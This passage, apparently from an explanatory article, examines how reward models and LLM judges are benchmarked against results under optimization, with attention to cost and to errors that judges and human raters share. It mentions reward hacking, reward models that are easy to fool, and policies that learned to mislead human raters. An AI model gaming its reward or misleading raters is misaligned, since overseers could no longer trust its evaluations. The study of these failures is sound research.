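| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Correct answer beats all nine | 94% |
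| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Share of the nine pairs | 41% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every correct answer beats every incorrect one | 94% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Share of the nine pairs | 89% |

RewardBench uses the 3% design for math. People wrote the correct answers and skipped steps, so these averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 after GPT-4o rewrote them step by step. The incorrect answers, which came from GPT-4, were long, like the rewritten ones. A reward model that scored short answers higher could therefore pick the correct answer in most of the original pairs without checking any math. Rewriting the correct answers removed much of this difference in length.

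Taking incorrect answers from several models also helped, because models usually make different mistakes, whereas rewriting one answer in three styles repeats the same mistake. When all the incorrect answers came from one model, the results depended heavily on which model the team picked.

Three of the reward models show what the better designs detect. The last two columns give the accuracy of the Mistral policy.

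| Reward model | One human answer against one from GPT-4 | One rewritten answer against nine | γ | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 7.0% | 0.99 | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 37.3% | 0.60 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 59.4% | 0.46 | 52.8% | 30.2% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the first benchmark and 10% on the second. The Oasst model scores very well on the first but below chance on the second, and its best-of-64 choices were almost useless.

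The design with nine incorrect answers comes from an earlier benchmark, RewardMATH. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while scores on RewardBench's math problems barely correlated with them. *AceMath* (2024) reports accuracy above 95% on those RewardBench problems, but about 30% or less for most reward models on RewardMATH.

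The larger number of comparisons doesn't explain that drop. A reward model with an independent 95% chance of beating each incorrect answer would beat all nine in 63% of cases. Most LLM judges did worse than the trained reward models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero when they graded answers separately, because they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same grade.

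The 2025 study also tested a design that compares three correct answers with three incorrect ones on programming and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. The design predicted programming results better than RewardBench and another existing benchmark did. On safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but the linear relationship was not significant. An LLM judged the safety results, which may have added noise.

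### Dependence on the optimizer

One objection to testing under optimization is that the result depends on the optimizer as much as on the evaluator. Changing the algorithm, the KL penalty or the length of training can change which evaluator looks best. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason to study γ instead of choosing benchmarks directly by their correlation with PPO results.

But γ also depends on an optimizer, and the benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. A benchmark that required every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one explained 94% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results. A benchmark that measured the share of correctly ordered pairs explained 89% of the variation in γ and 83% in PPO results. Kim and colleagues suggest that a stable learning signal matters more for PPO than a perfect ranking,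 and warn against designing benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible.

The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ten reward models are too few to distinguish 74% from 83%. Both are also far higher than the figure for the design with one human answer and one GPT-4 answer, whose published scores explain less than 1% of the variation in the same PPO results.

A more serious limitation is that the PPO runs were mild. Final accuracy ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, compared with 26.2% to 56.2% for best-of-64. *Reward Under Attack* later tested the two reward models with the lowest γ, from Skywork and Qwen, and found both easy to fool. A low γ up to n = 1,024 therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to use for heavy training.

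The test is still useful, because a developer wants to know how an evaluator will behave with one particular optimizer. But the developer should report the policy, algorithm and optimization strength with the result, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

### Cost

Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 inferences, because the model had to score 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. Few teams will do this for every reward model they consider, and Kim and colleagues call it impractical for benchmarking.

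Most tests can be much smaller. A team that will only use best-of-16 needs 8,000 scores for the same 500 problems. All candidate evaluators can score the same stored answers, so the team generates them only once. People need to rate only the answers each evaluator scores highest. With 200 prompts and five values of n, that is at most 1,000 ratings per evaluator, and fewer when the same answer scores highest at several values of n.

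The tests that need little compute can also rule out weak candidates early. A ranking test with varied answers would have eliminated the Oasst model with almost no compute. The team could then draw best-of-n curves for the few remaining candidates and do full training runs only for the last one or two.

### A metric chosen by correlation that worked

Choosing a metric by its correlation with human ratings doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that produces a metric from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. A language model proposes grading criteria, the tool adds suitable metrics from a bank of 48, and a regression weights them to predict the feedback. With Qwen3-32B as the grader, the resulting metrics had Kendall correlations of 0.15 to 0.38 with human judgments on five tasks.

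Ryan and colleagues then used such a metric as an optimization target. Their agent handled simulated airline customers on 50 tasks with a checkable result, half for training and half for testing. They fitted the metric to the true results of 200 training runs instead of human feedback. An optimizer then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the metric.

Optimizing for the evaluator's score raised success on the test tasks from 60% to 72%, a significant gain. Optimizing for the true result gave 68%. The margins of error were 6 and 11 points, so the two targets worked about equally well.

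A metric selected for its fit to a reference can therefore be a good target, and Ryan and colleagues showed this with the right evidence, actual results on held-out tasks. But they tested it on only one small set of tasks and with one mild optimizer, which rewrote the agent's prompt. This probably gives the agent fewer ways to exploit a metric than training its weights would. The regression had also selected two other metrics, but the tool dropped them because their coefficients were negative. Ryan and colleagues warn that a metric built from so few tasks can pick up quirks of the data, and recommend that people review it.

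### Errors that the outside standard shares

If the outside standard shares the evaluator's errors, adding more judges may not help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that if all the judges share an error, nobody can identify it from their scores alone. For example, if every judge adds 10 points to answers that sound confident, the scores are the same as if those answers were 10 points better.

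Human ratings can reveal errors that judges share, but noise in the ratings can also make unrelated errors look shared. Suppose we estimate each judge's error by subtracting the same human rating from its score. If that rating is 5 points too low, every judge's estimated error is 5 points too high. The covariance between two judges' estimated errors therefore includes the variance of the rating noise, even if their real errors are unrelated.

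*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* uses ratings of each answer from two people to keep rating noise from adding to the covariance between two judges' errors. The method subtracts one person's rating from the first judge's score and the other person's rating from the second judge's score. This removes the noise's contribution if the two people's errors are independent, but it can't remove a bias they share.

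### When systems absorb the judge

An evaluation standard that is independent of the systems it tests may not stay independent. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (Dietz, University of New Hampshire) makes this argument about search and question-answering systems. Researchers confirm that an LLM judge agrees with people on current systems. Developers then build the same kind of judge into their systems to rerank results or filter training data. The next leaderboard partly measures how closely each system imitates the judge, but nobody notices because the scores still look good.

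Dietz gives an extreme example. If we defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, BM25 would get a perfect score even though it isn't a perfect search engine.

The usual safeguards include several judges, judges from different model families, varied prompts and hidden labels. Dietz argues that developers can put anything in the evaluator into the system as well, except human judgment. For example, they can train against a whole ensemble of judges. Dietz therefore wants each round of evaluation to include fresh human ratings of the current systems. Dietz still says that using judges as components of a system improves results, even when people do the rating.

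The WMT25 contest fits this account, since only the human ratings corrected Shy-hunyuan-MT's inflated rank. The argument is weaker for a team working in private, because it can keep a judge out of training and selection and use it only for the final check. That protection weakens if the team keeps changing its system in response to the judge's verdicts.

Policies can also learn to mislead human raters, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Fresh human ratings can expose a system that has learned to satisfy an automated judge, but they aren't a reliable check on one that has learned to satisfy the raters.
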